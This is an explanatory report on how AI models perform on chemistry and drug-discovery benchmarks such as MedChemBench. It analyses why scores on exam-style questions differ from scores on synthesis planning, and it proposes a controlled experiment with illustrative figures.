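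*OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a structure problem in which models had to join a central piece and two side groups while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra was right in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were wrong every time. Sol made a ring of only 15 atoms, and Luna left the molecule in two unconnected pieces. A model with this weakness could not plan a synthesis route reliably, even with good knowledge of the reactions, because it would make mistakes about the structure of the molecule it was making.

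Another problem concerned three compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model had to predict how strongly each would act inside cells, how easily it would cross cell barriers and how quickly liver enzymes would break it down. In the results, which were hidden from the model, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed barriers more easily and lasted longer. To choose between them, the model has to predict how small changes in structure will affect all three properties, as well as know what each property means.

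The structure problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the PRMT5 problem depends on measurements the model has not seen. MatScope found a similar divide between calculating from supplied data and predicting new values for alloys. Planning usually involves both, and an exam of mostly self-contained problems would overstate how well a model can plan.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have seen the published sources. Memorized results would help most with numerical values, the top model's weakest area, so memorization probably explains little of its overall score. OpenAI also cautions that the results do not show whether a model can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions. A real team could test both PRMT5 compounds before choosing, but MedChemBench does not include that option. The metal-complex search suggests that testing can make a large difference.

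### Three causes of the gap

A model may do worse on a plan than on questions because of the kind of task, the tools available or the scoring rule.

The kind of task matters because a planner has to generate options instead of recognising them, keep track of earlier decisions and avoid errors over many steps. Tools can widen or close the gap between answering questions and planning. A catalogue makes route planning easier, while a complicated instrument interface can cause a model that understands the science to fail. In drug-discovery tasks, some agents gained as much as 17 points from a change of set-up alone, according to Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. The scoring rule also matters because exact matching can mark a sound plan as wrong.

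Most comparisons change at least two of these at once:

| Comparison | Kind of task | Tools or feedback | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond and SDE questions | Changed | Same | Partly changed |
| SDE's retrosynthesis questions and its routes | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| SDE's metal-complex questions and its search | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Structures and compound choice in MedChemBench | Changed | Same | Changed |
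| Kimi K2.5's routes on RetroBench (1%) and in the Solvent comparison (27%) | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Materials exams and AFMBench's microscope tasks | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| GPT-4o with and without 29 chemistry tools | Same | Changed | Same |

The last comparison, from ChemToolAgent, is the best controlled because the model got the same questions each time. However, it measures how tools affect answers, not how answering differs from planning. Kimi K2.5's two route-planning scores differ by 26 points, so a gap of that size between an exam and a planning test could also arise without any difference in the model's ability to plan.

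### A controlled test

A better test would use the same target molecules throughout and change one condition at a time. Suppose a group of chemists supplied 200 molecules that they had made but not yet published, each with a five-step route. Every model would face the targets in four versions, in separate sessions so that one version could not give away the answer to another:

| Version | What the model does | Tools | What the comparison measures |
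|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Proposes reactants for one molecule at a time | None | Knowledge of single reactions |
| Unaided plan | Writes the whole route | None | The cost of linking the steps, compared with the questions |
| Agent | Writes the whole route | Catalogue and reaction-prediction program | The effect of tools, compared with the unaided plan |
| Agent with outline | Fills in the details of a chemist's strategy | Same as the agent | The cost of finding the strategy, compared with the agent |

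The questions would be open-ended, so a model could not gain from guessing or from spotting an impossible option. The researchers would keep the model version, reasoning effort, output limit and number of attempts the same. They would score every answer twice, once by exact match with the chemists' route and once by whether the chemistry looks sound. Because the answers would be identical, any difference between the two scores would come from the scoring rule.

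Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 85% of the single-step questions acceptably. If it did equally well at each step of a route, it would complete 44% of the five-step routes (0.85⁵). Its unaided plans are sound for 30% of the targets, and only 6% match the chemists' routes exactly.

Only 14 points of the 79-point gap between the exam score (85%) and the exact-match score (6%) come from the difficulty of fitting the steps together. Another 41 come from needing five correct steps in a row, and 24 come from rejecting sound alternatives. The gap therefore would not show that the model cannot plan. If the agent version then reached 55%, tools would have more than made up for the 14-point loss from fitting the steps together.

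The fourth version has a precedent in Scale AI's *DrugDiscoveryBench*, a set of 82 tasks in early drug discovery, such as searching patents and analysing how a compound's structure affects its activity. Agents solved 76 of the 82 tasks when given an expert's sequence of steps and the necessary tools. This suggests that agents can carry out most of the individual steps and that much of the difficulty lies in choosing and organising them. These tasks mainly involve data and computation, so the relative difficulty of planning the steps and carrying them out could be different for a synthesis.

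A model's own route will pass through different intermediates from the chemists' route, so questions about the chemists' intermediates might be easier or harder than the steps the model has to solve. The researchers could correct for this by taking some questions from the models' own plans.

The same data would show whether a model's answers about a target predict the quality of its plan for that target. If a model produced sound plans for 60% of the molecules whose questions it had answered correctly and for 10% of the others, a chemist could use a few quick questions to decide when to trust its plan. If the two percentages were nearly equal, the answers wouldn't help the chemist decide, even if the model's average scores on questions and plans were similar.

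Testing whether exam rankings predict planning rankings would take many more models than SDE compared. With only five, the two rankings would have to match perfectly for the result to be statistically significant. With 20, a moderate correlation of about 0.45 would be enough. But 20 models attempting three kinds of plan for 200 targets would produce 12,000 routes, far more than chemists could review. An automatic checker would have to review most of them, and chemists could judge a random sample to measure how often the checker was wrong.
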